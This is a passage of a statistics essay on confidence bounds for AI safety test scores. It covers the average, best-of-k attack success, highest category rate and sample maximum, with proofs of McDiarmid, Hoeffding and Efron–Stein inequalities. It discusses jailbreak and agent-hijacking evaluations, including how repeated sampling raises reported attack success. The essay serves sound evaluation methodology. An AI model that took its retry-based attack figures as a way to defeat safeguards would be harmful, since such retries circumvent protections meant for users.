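# Do McDiarmid-style concentration bounds hold for best-of-n and worst-case safety scores?

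## Averages, best-of-k rates and maxima in safety testing

McDiarmid's inequality is a theorem about quantities calculated from independent random data. If no single data point can change such a quantity by much, the quantity will very probably be close to its expected value, and the theorem quantifies how close. Researchers use it to attach error margins to averages, but it also covers other quantities, so one can try it on the scores that AI safety testers publish. Many of those scores are maxima of some kind, such as whether any of a hundred attempts got past a model's safeguards, how often the strongest attack works, or how harmful the worst response was.

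Most of these tests have the same structure. The tester assembles a set of prompts, each of which is one test case, such as a harmful request or a scenario in which an AI agent meets a planted instruction. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Each attempt yields one response, which a judge (a person or a program) scores from 0, harmless, to 1, fully harmful. Many judges give only 0 or 1, in which case a 1 counts as a success for the attacker. Each prompt has a per-attempt success probability, the chance that a single attempt at it succeeds. The tester can't observe this probability directly, only the judge's scores.

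### Four statistics from one table

Suppose a tester makes four attempts at each of five prompts, which fall into two categories of harm, A and B.

| Prompt | Category | Verdicts on the four attempts | Successes | At least one success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 | A | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| 5 | B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | yes |

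Write X(i, j) for the verdict on attempt j at prompt i. The twenty verdicts give four different headline numbers.

| Statistic | How to compute it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | mean of X(i, j) over all prompts and attempts | 4/20 = 20% |
| Best-of-k success rate (ASR@k), here with k = 4 | for each prompt, the maximum of X(i, j) over its k attempts; then the mean over prompts | 2/5 = 40% |
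| Highest category rate | for each category, the mean of X(i, j); then the maximum over categories | larger of 1/12 and 3/8 = 37.5% |
| Sample maximum | maximum of X(i, j) over all prompts and attempts | 1 |

The statistics differ in when the maximum is taken. The best-of-k rate takes the maximum for each prompt, then averages across prompts. The highest category rate averages within each category, then takes the maximum across categories. A tester who tries several attacks on the same prompts and reports the strongest is doing the same thing with attacks in place of categories. The sample maximum involves no averaging. With 0-or-1 verdicts, it records only whether any attempt succeeded. It carries more information when the judge gives graded scores, since the worst of a thousand responses might then score 0.35 or 0.9.

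The true worst case is the highest score that any prompt or response in the whole population could produce, whether or not a tester observes it. The sample maximum can never exceed it. In the table the two are equal because the sample maximum is 1, the top of the scale. If the tester had left out prompts 3 and 5, the same model would have produced twelve zeros and a sample maximum of 0, but the true worst case would still have been 1. A run of zeros therefore doesn't rule out a true worst case of 1, whereas a single success establishes it if the judge scored that response correctly.

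### Why testers report maxima

The usual reason for reporting a best-of-k rate is that an attacker can try again. In 2025, staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, tested AI agents for hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or a web page divert the agent from its user's task. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* points out that many evaluation frameworks measure an attack from a single attempt, although an attacker who can easily retry is more likely to succeed eventually. In the agency's tests, the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80% when staff tried each attack 25 times.

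If attempts on a prompt are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of p = 0.01, where the chance of at least one success rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90, although the model is equally vulnerable on each attempt. They add that the formula may not describe attacks that adapt to earlier failures.

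One success may also be enough to do serious damage. In one hijacking task, the agent downloads and runs a malicious script, and a single run could enable a range of further attacks. Averaging that task with one that sends a harmless stray email hides the difference in harm, so NIST recommends looking at the rate for each task as well as the aggregate. Testers single out the strongest attack for similar reasons. In NIST's tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack its testers developed against that particular model succeeded 81% of the time. The single-attempt rate is still the relevant one when an attacker gets only one chance.

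### Where best-of-k scoring came from

Best-of-k scoring came into general use through computer programming, where success is the desired outcome. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translates pseudocode into working programs by searching through candidate translations within a budget of 100 compilations. The search raised the share of problems solved from 25.6%, with only the top candidate, to 44.7%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted the metric under the name pass@k, credited it to Kulal and colleagues, and supplied an unbiased estimator for it. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. They noted that pass@k amounts to scoring the best of k samples when an oracle that already knows the tests chooses it. A programmer without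 tests has no such oracle, but an attacker often does, because the attacker can see which response is useful.

Safety researchers were already using maxima before the 2021 paper. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) scored 25 continuations of each prompt for toxicity and reported the expected maximum toxicity over the 25 and the probability that at least one scored 0.5 or higher. The first metric averages the maximum graded score over prompts, and the second is effectively a best-of-25 success rate. Both metrics increase with k, as *Aya Model* (2024) warned when it applied them to a multilingual model, so a best-of-k figure means little unless k is reported.

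The counterpart to pass@k is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced it in *τ-bench* (2024) for customer-service agents, which are of little use if they handle a request correctly only some of the time. For a task with success probability p and independent attempts, pass^k is p^k, which falls as k increases, while pass@k rises. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, the model Kimi-K3 has a pass@20 of 93.89% and a pass^20 of 17.60%.

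If a safe response counts as the success, pass^k is the share of prompts on which the model stays safe in all k attempts, which equals 1 − ASR@k. In the five-prompt table that share is 60%, because the model stayed safe in every attempt on prompts 1, 2 and 4, and any error margin for the 40% ASR@4 applies unchanged to the 60%. If a successful attack counts as the success instead, pass^4 is 0%, because no prompt produced an unsafe response in all four attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) defines a similarly strict attack success rate, whose threshold tightens with the number of repeat evaluations to filter out prompts that succeeded once by luck. This rate can fall sharply between one evaluation and ten, so two papers on the same attack could both report an "attack success rate at 10", with one figure above the single-attempt rate and the other below it.

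### Statistics and their targets

Each number in the second table is a statistic computed from twenty attempts, so a second run of the same test would probably change it. A statistic's target is the fixed quantity it is meant to estimate. The target of the 20% average could be either the mean per-attempt success probability over these five prompts or the mean over the larger population of prompts they came from. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) makes the same distinction for benchmarks in general, between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The estimate can be the same for both targets, but the second needs a wider margin of error to allow for the choice of prompts as well.

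When a score is a maximum, it is easier to overlook what the score is meant to estimate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a NeurIPS position paper, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that attack success rates are comparable only when they estimate comparable targets and each rate measures its target accurately, which depends on the choice of prompts and on judges' errors. They give the analogy of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three. These figures don't show which treatment is better, and enrolling more patients would not help.

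Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model to comply with requests that it would normally refuse. In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared their own method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, GCG, on a Llama 2 chat model, and found success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. But their method drew 392 responses for each prompt and submitted the highest-scoring one for the final verdict, while GCG got a single response per prompt. The comparison is therefore in effect between a best-of-392 rate and a single-attempt rate. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a per-attempt success probability of 0.01 yields at least one success in 392 attempts 98% of the time. An attacker who can make 392 attempts is arguably more dangerous, and 0.89 is a good measure of the share of prompts that give way to that attacker, but it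 isn't evidence that the method beats GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also count the best of 392 responses for GCG.

To measure the effect of extra attempts, they reran part of the study with 100 prompts, drawing 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed steadily as the output became more random. This happened because the best-of-k rate depends on how the success probabilities are spread over prompts. Five prompts with a probability of 0.2 each have an average rate of 20% and an expected best-of-4 rate of 59%. One prompt that always succeeds and four that never do have the same average, but their best-of-k rate is 20% for any number of attempts. More randomness raised some prompts' success probabilities above zero while leaving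 the average about the same. A precise estimate of either the average or the best-of-k rate can therefore leave the other very uncertain.

The same problem affects rankings of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues put unmodified prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each and got a best-of-50 rate of 0.83. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 0.88 in an earlier comparison with roughly as many attempts, though the judges were not identical, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack scored 64% and another 32% under the original attempt budgets, but the first scored 16% and the second 66% when both were limited to five responses per prompt. That change also cut the first attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of attempts doesn't account for the whole reversal.

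Metric names don't reliably identify the quantity being measured. Some papers use "Top-1" for a best-of-k rate and others for the rate of the single best attack, which are different rows of the table above. Anthropic has published results for a "Best-of-N" attacker that gets 100 attempts in each test environment, with a rate of 1.4% for the older model Claude Opus 4.5 under improved safeguards. That rate is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts succeeded, which could be much higher.

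Chouldechova and colleagues list two possible targets when a tester reports the highest success rate among several attacks. One is the success probability of the attack that is truly best, measured on fresh prompts. The other is the expected value of the highest observed rate when the same prompts are used both to choose the attack and to score it. Chance raises some observed rates and lowers others, and choosing the highest favours those it raised, so for a fixed set of attacks the second target is at least as large as the first. McDiarmid's inequality gives a margin around a statistic's own expected value. For the highest observed rate, that value is the second target, which may not be the quantity of interest.

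Let S be one of the four statistics, computed from a single test run, and let δ be a small tolerated chance of error, such as 5%. For which S is there a margin t, narrow enough to be informative, such that S lies within t of a fixed target with probability at least 1 − δ? Is that target the expected value of S, the underlying success rate the tester had in mind, or the true worst case?

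## The bounded-differences inequality and why it works for averages

McDiarmid's inequality supplies a margin t for a very wide class of statistics. Write the statistic as f(X_1, …, X_n), where f is the rule for computing it and X_1 to X_n are its inputs, such as the verdicts on n attempts. The inequality has two premises:

- The inputs are independent. They don't need to have the same distribution, so one prompt can be much easier to attack than another.
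- Replacing input i with any other possible value, while the other inputs stay the same, changes f by at most a constant c_i. This constant is the sensitivity of f to input i. It has to cover every combination of values that the other inputs could take, however unlikely.

If both premises hold, then for every t > 0

P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (c_1² + … + c_n²)).

Here E f is the expected value of f, its average over endless repetitions of the whole test. The chance that f falls short of E f by t or more has the same bound, so doubling the right-hand side covers errors in both directions. Setting the doubled bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin

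t = √( (c_1² + … + c_n²) × ln(2/δ) / 2 ).

The bound holds whatever the shape of the distributions, even when n is small. *McDiarmid's inequality*, a proof checked by the proof assistant Isabelle, adds only the technical condition that f be measurable, which any average or maximum of scores satisfies.

### The proof, one input at a time

The standard proof, which Zhao gives in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, tracks a forecast of f as the inputs come in. The initial forecast Z_0 is E f. After i inputs, the forecast Z_i is the expected value of f given those i values. After all n inputs, Z_n is f itself. The total error f − E f is therefore the sum of n revisions, D_i = Z_i − Z_(i−1). Probabilists call the sequence of forecasts Z_0, ..., Z_n a Doob martingale.

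The forecast for the average of four verdicts, each with a 0.2 chance of being 1, starts at 0.20. If the first verdict is 1, the forecast rises to (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.40. Three verdicts of 0 then lower it to 0.35, 0.30 and finally 0.25, the observed average.

Given the earlier inputs, each revision has an expected value of zero, because any predictable change would already be in the forecast. Its possible values lie in an interval of length at most c_i. In the example, every revision is either +0.20 or −0.05. These values differ by 0.25, which is how much changing one of the four verdicts can change the average.

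The proof needs independence to bound the interval length, as Hsu shows in *McDiarmid's Inequality* (2024). Because the later inputs are independent of input i, they have the same distribution whichever value input i takes. The gap between the forecasts under two possible values of input i is therefore an average of differences that are each at most c_i. If the later inputs depended on input i, a new value for it could shift all of them at once, and the revision could be much larger than c_i.

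The next step limits how widely a revision can swing. It works with exponentials, because the exponential of a sum is a product and the proof can then handle the revisions one at a time. Hoeffding's lemma states that if D has an expected value of zero and lies in an interval of length c, then for any number λ

E[exp(λD)] ≤ exp(λ²c²/8).

The proof of the lemma replaces the exponential curve over the interval with the straight line joining its ends, which lies on or above it. The expected value of that line is the same as if D took only the two end values. The logarithm of this expected value, as a function of λc, has value and slope zero at the origin, and its second derivative has the form u(1 − u) for some u between 0 and 1. Since u(1 − u) never exceeds 1/4, the logarithm never exceeds λ²c²/8. The quantity u(1 − u) is the variance of a 0-or-1 variable that equals 1 with probability u, so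 by bounding it at 1/4, the proof discards the actual variance and uses the largest possible one.

Applying the lemma to each revision in turn, from the last back to the first, and multiplying the results gives

E[exp(λ(f − E f))] ≤ exp(λ²(c_1² + … + c_n²)/8).

Markov's inequality turns this into a probability. It states that a non-negative quantity reaches a level a with probability at most its expected value divided by a. Here the quantity is exp(λ(f − E f)) and the level is exp(λt), with λ positive, so

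P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt + λ²(c_1² + … + c_n²)/8).

This holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the value that minimizes the right-hand side, λ = 4t/(c_1² + … + c_n²). The exponent then becomes −2t²/(c_1² + … + c_n²), as in the theorem. Applying the same argument to −f gives the bound for errors in the other direction.

### Error margins for averages

If f is the average of n scores between 0 and 1, replacing one score changes f by at most 1/n. Every c_i is then 1/n, their squares add up to 1/n, and the bound becomes exp(−2nt²). This is Hoeffding's 1963 inequality, which McDiarmid's result extends from sums to general functions, as Rio (2013) notes in *On McDiarmid's concentration inequality*.

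With 400 prompts, one attempt at each and δ = 5%, the two-sided margin is √(ln 40 / 800) = 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, so it is 13.6 points with 100 prompts and 3.4 with 1,600. For the twenty verdicts in the five-prompt table, with the prompts held fixed, the margin is 30 points either side of the observed 20%.

Averages suit the inequality because each input affects the result less as n grows, and because E f equals the target. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so this holds whether the target is the mean over 400 fixed prompts or, if the tester drew the prompts independently, the population mean. The 6.8-point margin is valid in both cases because the theorem allows the inputs to have different distributions.

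### The price of ignoring variance

Suppose the model gives a harmful response on 12 of the 400 prompts, a failure rate of 3%. McDiarmid's inequality puts the true rate between 0% and 9.8%. This interval is correct but loose, because the margin would be the same 6.8 points if the model had failed on 200 prompts. A 0-or-1 verdict has a variance of 0.25, the maximum, when the failure rate is 50%, but only 0.029 when it is 3%. When failures are rare, the average therefore varies much less than the inequality allows.

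An exact binomial interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses this information. If the 400 verdicts are independent and share one failure probability, the number of failures has a binomial distribution. The lower end of the interval is the probability at which 12 or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the probability at which 12 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. With 12 failures observed, the interval is about 1.6% to 5.2%. The tester would need nearly ten times as many prompts for McDiarmid's inequality to put the upper end equally close to the observed 3%.

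The empirical Bernstein interval is a compromise that works for graded scores as well as for 0-or-1 verdicts. In the version that *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives, the margin is

√(2s² ln(3/δ)/n) + 7 ln(3/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where s² is the observed variance of the scores. For 12 failures in 400 each term contributes about 2.4 points, a total of 4.8. The second term doesn't depend on the variance, and in small samples it can outweigh everything gained from the first. As *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows, there is a sample size below which the empirical Bernstein bound is looser than Hoeffding's whatever the variance. By its formula, with δ = 5%, that size is a little over 40.

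| Method | 95% interval for 12 failures in 400 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid or Hoeffding | 0% to 9.8% | guaranteed |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0% to 7.8% | guaranteed |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 1.6% to 5.2% | guaranteed for 0-or-1 verdicts |
| Wilson score | 1.7% to 5.2% | approximate |
| Normal approximation | 1.3% to 4.7% | approximate, often too low in small samples |

The last row is the textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for small evaluations. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3 to 100 questions each and checked how often various intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula is least accurate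 when nearly all the verdicts agree, which is common in safety testing. If the model passes every prompt, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point as if the result were certain.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide in practice. For 12 failures in 400, all three have an upper end of about 5.2%, so a tester who needs guaranteed coverage rather than good coverage on average can use Clopper–Pearson, the exact interval, with almost no loss of precision.

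In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) looks at evaluations with fewer than 100 items and, like Bowyer and colleagues, warns against bootstrap intervals, which are built by repeatedly resampling the observed scores. If every observed verdict is 0, every resample is all zeros too, so the interval has zero width. Arawjo also cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

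Even the exact binomial interval can be wider than necessary when the target is the rate on one fixed set of prompts. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, its average is 50% in every run, with no sampling noise. Methods designed for a population of problems still give this average a margin of error, and McDiarmid's would be 6.8 points for 400 such problems.

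Real evaluations can come fairly close to this. Ye fitted a distribution of success probabilities to data from repeated runs of a language model, then considered the share of problems solved at least k times in 128 runs. For the median k, the variance of that share on a fixed problem set was 5.8% of the variance used in a population-based interval. NIST found the same effect on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions. Intervals for benchmark accuracy based on the usual standard error of the average were much wider than those from a method that accounts for the fixed questions. The wide intervals remain valid for the fixed set, but they can be too wide to reveal a real difference between two models tested on it.

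### True bounds that are empty

McDiarmid's inequality still holds, even when f is a maximum. If the inputs are independent scores between 0 and 1, any maximum of them, or of their averages, satisfies the second premise with constants c_i no greater than 1. But the margin may be wider than the whole scale, in which case the bound is uninformative, because a rate between 0% and 100% is always within 100 points of its expected value.

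A claim based on the inequality can be false only if one of its assumptions fails, either because the attempts are not independent or because the tester used constants that are too small. For example, a tester who applied the 6.8-point margin for an average of 400 scores to the largest of those scores would be using c_i = 1/400 where the theorem requires c_i = 1.

Wallstrom (2013), in *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems*, worked out when the inequality is an improvement on the trivial bound. Engineers had proposed using it to certify complex systems, by checking that a system could tolerate any deviation up to McDiarmid's margin. Wallstrom, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared that margin with the full range of f, the gap R between its largest and smallest possible values. If E f lies midway between them, f can never deviate from it by more than R/2. McDiarmid's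 margin for a one-sided error probability ε is at least

(R/2) × √(2 ln(1/ε)/n_eff), where n_eff = (c_1 + … + c_n)² / (c_1² + … + c_n²).

The effective number of inputs, n_eff, equals n when all the sensitivities are the same and is small when a few inputs dominate, however many others there are. McDiarmid's margin can be narrower than the trivial one only if n_eff exceeds 2 ln(1/ε), which is 10.6 for ε = 0.005. Below that, the trivial bound is narrower, and the chance of exceeding it is zero. In the computational models Wallstrom considered, n_eff was often only three or four, so the trivial bound was better. McDiarmid's margin also shrinks slowly as n_eff grows. At ε = 0.005, reducing it to a tenth of the range takes an n_eff above 265.

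An average of n equally weighted scores has n_eff = n. At the two-sided 5% level, the bound gives a margin narrower than the trivial 50 points once n reaches eight, so 400 prompts are far more than enough for a useful bound.

A large n_eff is necessary but not sufficient. Wallstrom's example is a product of n inputs that each lie between 0 and 1. If all the other inputs equal 1, changing the remaining one from 1 to 0 also changes the product from 1 to 0, so every c_i is 1 and n_eff is n. The product always lies between 0 and 1, but for 100 inputs McDiarmid's two-sided 95% margin is 13.6. The largest of n scores has the same sensitivities.

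Wallstrom attributes the weakness to the fact that the inequality uses only how far each input could move f, and not how likely such a move is. The bound therefore has to hold for the least favourable distributions, such as one that puts half its weight on each extreme. Sharper versions of the theorem that use only the sensitivities have the same limitation, though they can be much tighter when one input dominates. Rio gives an example with one input of sensitivity 49 and 99 inputs of sensitivity 1. McDiarmid's inequality caps the chance that f exceeds its expected value by 75 or more at 1.1%, and Rio's refinement lowers the cap to 0.0000027%. But for the average over 400 prompts, Rio's refinement would narrow the 6.8-point margin by less than a hundredth of a point.

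A more promising way to narrow the margin is to choose smaller values of c_i. The proof requires only that each forecast revision stay within an interval of length c_i, and Zhao points out that this interval can be much shorter than the worst-case change in f. The forecast depends on the average effect of replacing an input, which may be very small even when the effect is large for a few combinations of the other inputs.

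### The expected value and the target

McDiarmid's inequality limits the distance between f and E f but gives no information about the value of E f. Zhao illustrates this with the chromatic number of a random network, the fewest colours needed to colour its nodes so that no two linked nodes match. Redrawing all the links of one node changes this number by at most 1, so for a network of n nodes it stays within a window of order √n around its expected value. Mathematicians knew this before they knew the expected value. Similarly, Rinaldo and Jahja (2018), in *Advanced Statistical Theory*, use the inequality to show that the largest gap between observed and true frequencies over a collection of events concentrates around its expected value, but they need further tools to find that value.

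Even an average can have the wrong expected value, for instance if the judge marks harmless responses as harmful. For a statistic that involves a maximum, the difference between E f and the target can account for most of the error.

One of the methods in Ye's comparison shows how much larger. For a benchmark of m problems, take the share that a model solves at least k times, compare it with its expected value, and let f be the largest gap over all k. Replacing the results on one problem changes f by at most 1/m, the same sensitivity as for an average. With error probability α, the method allows for a gap of

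4/√m + √(ln(1/α)/(2m)).

With 400 problems and α = 5%, the second term is 6.1 points. This is McDiarmid's margin for how far the largest gap might rise above its expected value. The first term, 20 points, allows for the expected value itself and has to come from a separate argument. This allowance is larger than it needs to be when the problems are independent draws from one population, because a sharper theorem then bounds the largest gap directly with a total margin of 6.8 points.

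## The largest of n scores

Write M for the sample maximum of n independent scores between 0 and 1. If every score but one is 0, changing the remaining score from 0 to 1 moves M from 0 to 1. This is true of any of the n scores, so every constant c_i in McDiarmid's inequality is 1, the squares add up to n, and

P(M − E M ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n).

Extra attempts weaken the bound because its exponent is divided by n, rather than multiplied by n as it is for an average. The one-sided 95% margin is √(n ln 20 / 2), which is 1.2 for a single score, 12.2 for 100 scores and 38.7 for 1,000. The margin is wider than the scale even for a single score and grows with n, so the bound is uninformative for every n. Knowing that the judge never scores above 0.2 would divide both the margin and the range of M by five, so the bound would still be uninformative.

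### A maximum that behaves like a coin toss

No inequality can give a useful margin for M if it assumes only that the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1. McDiarmid's inequality is loose even for averages when failures are rare, but a sharper inequality with the same assumptions would not solve the problem for M.

Suppose verdicts are 0 or 1 and each of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds with probability 0.000693. All 1,000 fail with probability (1 − 0.000693)^1000, which is 0.50. The largest score, M, is therefore 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its expected value is 0.5 and M differs from it by 0.5 in every run. An interval shorter than the whole scale can't contain both 0 and 1, so one chosen in advance contains M at most half the time. The example works for any number of attempts n if each succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−1/n), so a larger test can have the same problem.

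A similar example shows that a 95% margin around E M must be at least about 0.95 wide to hold for all distributions. If the success probability is lowered until at least one success occurs in just over 5% of runs, E M is just over 0.05. In those runs M is 1, which is about 0.95 above E M.

Letting the margin depend on the data doesn't help much either. Suppose all 1,000 attempts fail. A model against which no attempt can succeed would produce this result every time, so a valid 95% interval for E M has to include 0. It also has to include the E M of every model that has more than a 5% chance of producing this result. For some of those models E M is almost 0.95, so the interval covers 95% of the scale.

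The average of the same 1,000 verdicts has a standard deviation of only 0.0008. One more success moves the average by 0.001 but can move the maximum by 1.

With 1,000 attempts, a per-attempt success probability of 0.000693 makes M equally likely to be 0 or 1, but M is also unstable at many other probabilities. If q is the chance of at least one success, the variance of M is q(1 − q), and q lies between 5% and 95% whenever the expected number of successes is between about 0.05 and 3. For 1,000 attempts, that covers per-attempt success probabilities from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 330. If the success probability is fixed, q eventually rises above 95% as attempts accumulate. At 0.000693, the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is only 0.1%. The maximum is unstable when successes are about as rare as the test can detect, which may easily be the case for a well-defended model.

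The smaller constants Zhao suggests, based on how far each input can move the forecast of M, don't make the bound useful here. If every attempt so far has failed, the forecast is the chance that a later one succeeds, and a success raises it to 1. The forecasts after a success and after a failure differ by 0.5 for the first attempt and by 1 for the last. Using these differences as the constants reduces the margin from 38.7 to 28.5.

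### A maximum steadier than the average

Now suppose the judge gives graded scores and each of the 1,000 scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value of M is 1000/1001, or 0.999, and its standard deviation is about 0.001. In 95% of runs M exceeds 0.997. The average has a standard deviation of 0.009, so it varies about nine times as much as the maximum.

McDiarmid's margin for M is still 38.7, because the inequality uses only the number of scores and their range. The bound is uninformative whether the maximum hardly varies or takes one of two values with equal probability, so it is not evidence that a reported maximum is unreliable.

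### The gap between the two largest scores

The difference between the two examples lies in how far the largest score stands above the second largest. The Efron–Stein inequality makes this precise. Let f be any statistic of independent inputs with a finite variance, and for each i let f_i be a prediction of f from all the inputs except input i. Then

Var(f) ≤ E[(f − f_1)²] + … + E[(f − f_n)²].

Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012), in *Concentration inequalities*, prove it from the same forecast revisions D_i that appear in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality:

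1. Because each revision has an expected value of zero given the earlier ones, the cross terms vanish when we square their sum, and Var(f) = E[D_1²] + … + E[D_n²].
2. Let g_i be the expected value of f given every input except input i. Because the inputs are independent, D_i equals the expected value of f − g_i given the first i inputs. The square of an expected value is never more than the expected value of the square, so E[D_i²] ≤ E[(f − g_i)²].
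3. Among all predictions that ignore input i, g_i has the smallest mean squared error. Any other prediction f_i can only make the right-hand side larger.

For the maximum, a convenient prediction is the largest of the other n − 1 scores. If score i is not the largest, leaving it out changes nothing and the prediction is exact. If it is the largest, the prediction is the second-largest score, M_2, and the error is M − M_2. Only one of the n terms can therefore be non-zero in any run, and

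Var(M) ≤ E[(M − M_2)²].

Boucheron and Thomas (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for order statistics*, derive this as one case of a result about the k-th largest score.

In the coin-toss example, the gap M − M_2 is 1 if exactly one attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. Exactly one attempt succeeds with probability 1000 × 0.000693 × (1 − 0.000693)^999 = 0.347, so the bound on the variance is 0.347, while the true variance is 0.25. For n uniform scores, the expected squared gap is 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)). With 1,000 scores, this gives a bound of 0.000002, while the true variance is 0.000001.

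| 1,000 attempts | 0-or-1 verdicts, success probability 0.000693 | Uniform scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the average | 0.0008 | 0.009 |
| Standard deviation of the maximum | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| McDiarmid's one-sided 95% margin for the maximum | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Variance of the maximum | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| Efron–Stein bound on that variance | 0.347 | 0.000002 |

Putting McDiarmid's constants into the Efron–Stein inequality instead gives Var(M) ≤ n/4, which is 250 in both examples. The constants allow each of the 1,000 scores to move the maximum by 1, and the sum adds up all 1,000 moves. But in any actual run, at most one score would change the maximum if removed.

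A variance bound also gives a margin through Chebyshev's inequality, because the chance that a quantity differs from its expected value by t or more is at most its variance divided by t². With the Efron–Stein bounds, the 95% margin is 0.006 for the uniform scores and 2.6 for the coin toss, where the margin is necessarily too wide to be informative.

These calculations use the expected squared gap, which depends on the distribution of scores, but a tester sees only one gap per run. The squared gap from a single run is a jackknife estimate of the variance. This estimate is too high on average, which is how Efron and Stein originally stated their result, but it can be badly wrong in any one run. In the coin-toss example, half of all runs have no successes and another 15% have two or more. The gap is 0 in all of these, so in 65% of runs the tester would estimate a variance of zero, even though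 the maximum is equally likely to be a success or a failure. To use the inequality safely, the tester needs either many separate batches of attempts or a justified assumption about how quickly scores become rarer near the top of the scale.

### How quickly maxima settle down

Some distributions fall between the two examples, with maxima that become steadier with more attempts, but slowly. Boucheron and Thomas study the best-known case, the largest of n independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). These draws have no upper limit, so McDiarmid's inequality doesn't apply. The standard substitute for Gaussian data bounds the variance by 1 for any function that never changes by more than the distance between its inputs. The maximum meets this condition, but the bound doesn't improve with n, while the true variance falls in proportion to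 1/log n. For large n it is roughly π²/(12 ln n), or 0.12 for a thousand draws and 0.06 for a million. This thousandfold increase in draws halves the variance of the maximum, while it would divide the variance of an average by a thousand.

Boucheron and Thomas use the gap inequality to prove an upper bound that shrinks at the correct 1/log n rate, but its constants are so large that it doesn't fall below the naive value of 1 until n reaches about 2.4 million. Most of this loss comes from the later steps of the proof, which replace the expected squared gap with an explicit formula. The gap inequality adds little, since for Gaussian draws the expected squared gap is only about 1.21 times the maximum's variance when n is large. The ratio is 2 for uniform scores and larger when scores cluster near the top of the scale, though in that case the maximum barely varies.

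The gap also controls the chance of large deviations, provided that the distribution has a non-decreasing hazard rate. Roughly, this means that the higher a score already is, the less likely it is to be much higher still. Gaussian and uniform scores satisfy the condition. With Δ = M − M_2 and any λ ≥ 0, Boucheron and Thomas show that

ln E[exp(λ(M − E M))] ≤ (λ/2) × E[Δ(exp(λΔ) − 1)],

which leads to a tail bound by the same use of Markov's inequality as in McDiarmid's proof. Rare successes scored 0 or 1 don't satisfy the condition, so there is no conflict with the coin-toss example.

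Reporting the tenth-largest score instead of the largest gives a more stable result for Gaussian draws, because Boucheron and Thomas's bound on the variance of the k-th largest falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. But it does not guarantee stability for other distributions. If each of 1,000 attempts succeeds with probability 0.0097, ten or more succeed about half the time, so the tenth-largest score is about as likely to be a success as a failure.

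The largest of n actual safety scores can vary much more than the largest of n uniform scores and much less than a coin toss. *RealToxicityPrompts* includes figures for GPT-2 writing text with no prompt, so that every output comes from the same distribution. The largest of 25 toxicity scores averaged 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.04 for the largest of 25 uniform scores and 0.5 for a coin toss. After further training on non-toxic text, the model's average maximum fell to 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.13. That is a substantial improvement, but a tester who compared one batch of 25 outputs from each model would quite often see the improved model do worse, because the average difference of 0.14 is smaller than the standard deviation of the difference between the two maxima. Averages over many batches can show the improvement clearly, but McDiarmid's one-sided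 margin for a single maximum of 25 is 6.1, which is too large to help a tester decide how many batches to run.

### Sharper inequalities that still come out empty

Several refinements of McDiarmid's inequality look better suited to the maximum, because they don't add up n worst cases. The simplest, which Boucheron and colleagues prove, uses the amount by which f could fall if someone changed input i alone. If the squares of these n amounts never add up to more than v, then

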